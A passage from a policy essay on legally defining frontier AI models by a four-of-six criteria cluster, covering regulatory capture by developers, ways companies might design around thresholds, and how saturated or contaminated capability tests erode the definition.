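Developers already take a close interest in who will test their models. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with a stronger CAISI as the government's main evaluator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would also turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. The proposal may be good policy, but a company that helps design its regulator will prefer a design it finds acceptable.

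The White House framework shows how access can give large companies an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes technology companies proposing ideas that would preserve their federal contracts while the administration worked with firms on undisclosed safety measures. Officials who depend on the same few companies for advice, information and software are poorly placed to set criteria that those companies dislike.

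Capture can lead to strict rules as well as weak ones, because an established developer with a large legal department may welcome criteria that are expensive for newcomers to meet.

A cluster gives lobbyists more provisions to try to change than a single threshold does. The model clause has six tests, six cut-offs and a value of k, and a small change to any of them could exempt one company's model. Everyone would notice if a single threshold rose from 10^26 to 10^27, but if the cut-off for criterion (c) rose from eight hours to ten, few people outside the industry would know which models the law no longer covered.

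The legislature can limit this by fixing k and the list of dangerous abilities in the statute, leaving the panel to advise on the tests. That would give up some of the flexibility that premise 3 requires. The agency could also publish the panel's votes and objections, as the ICTV does in its proposal forms, and accept proposals from anyone.

Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards for private auditors of AI companies that would also suit a panel. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Strict rules of this kind would exclude many of the people who know most about the newest models, because they work for the developers. The panel could still question them as witnesses without giving them a vote.

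### Developers who adjust to the criteria

Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to get frontier abilities while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model answers. Accounting rules can create further loopholes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that developers could leave out substantial parts of their work if the rules excluded repeated computations and abandoned branches of development.

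A cluster definition is harder to evade when a model meets well over the required number of criteria. The developer of the large general model could avoid a compute rule by reducing one number, but to avoid the four-of-six rule it would have to stop meeting three criteria. The distilled model meets exactly four, so its developer only has to stop meeting whichever one is easiest to drop. It could limit the service to nine million monthly users, or sell the same model under two names and argue that each has its own users.

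A legislature should want developers to make some adjustments. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens to avoid criterion (e), the law has worked, provided the knowledge is gone and a little fine-tuning can't restore it. But reducing the parameter count or capping the number of users changes the classification without necessarily reducing the danger, which is a reason to prefer criteria that describe the danger itself.

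Tests of ability become less useful over time, however. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, so a high score no longer shows that the model can do the task. Or every new model may score so high that the test cannot distinguish between them. Suppose the best model of a year ago scored 97 per cent on the general tests in criterion (b), and most new models, including small ones, now score 97 or 98. Nearly all of them would meet the criterion, although some are far less capable than others on harder work.

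When a criterion stops being useful, the rule also changes without anyone deciding to change it. If every model meets (b), "at least four of six" becomes "at least three of five" in practice. If a test becomes so unreliable that the agency suspends it, the rule becomes "at least four of five", which is stricter than the legislature intended.

The agency can slow this down by keeping the questions secret while publishing the kinds of ability it tests and the threshold score. It should also have harder tests ready before the old ones fail. The statute should require the agency to reconsider k whenever it retires a test without replacing it.
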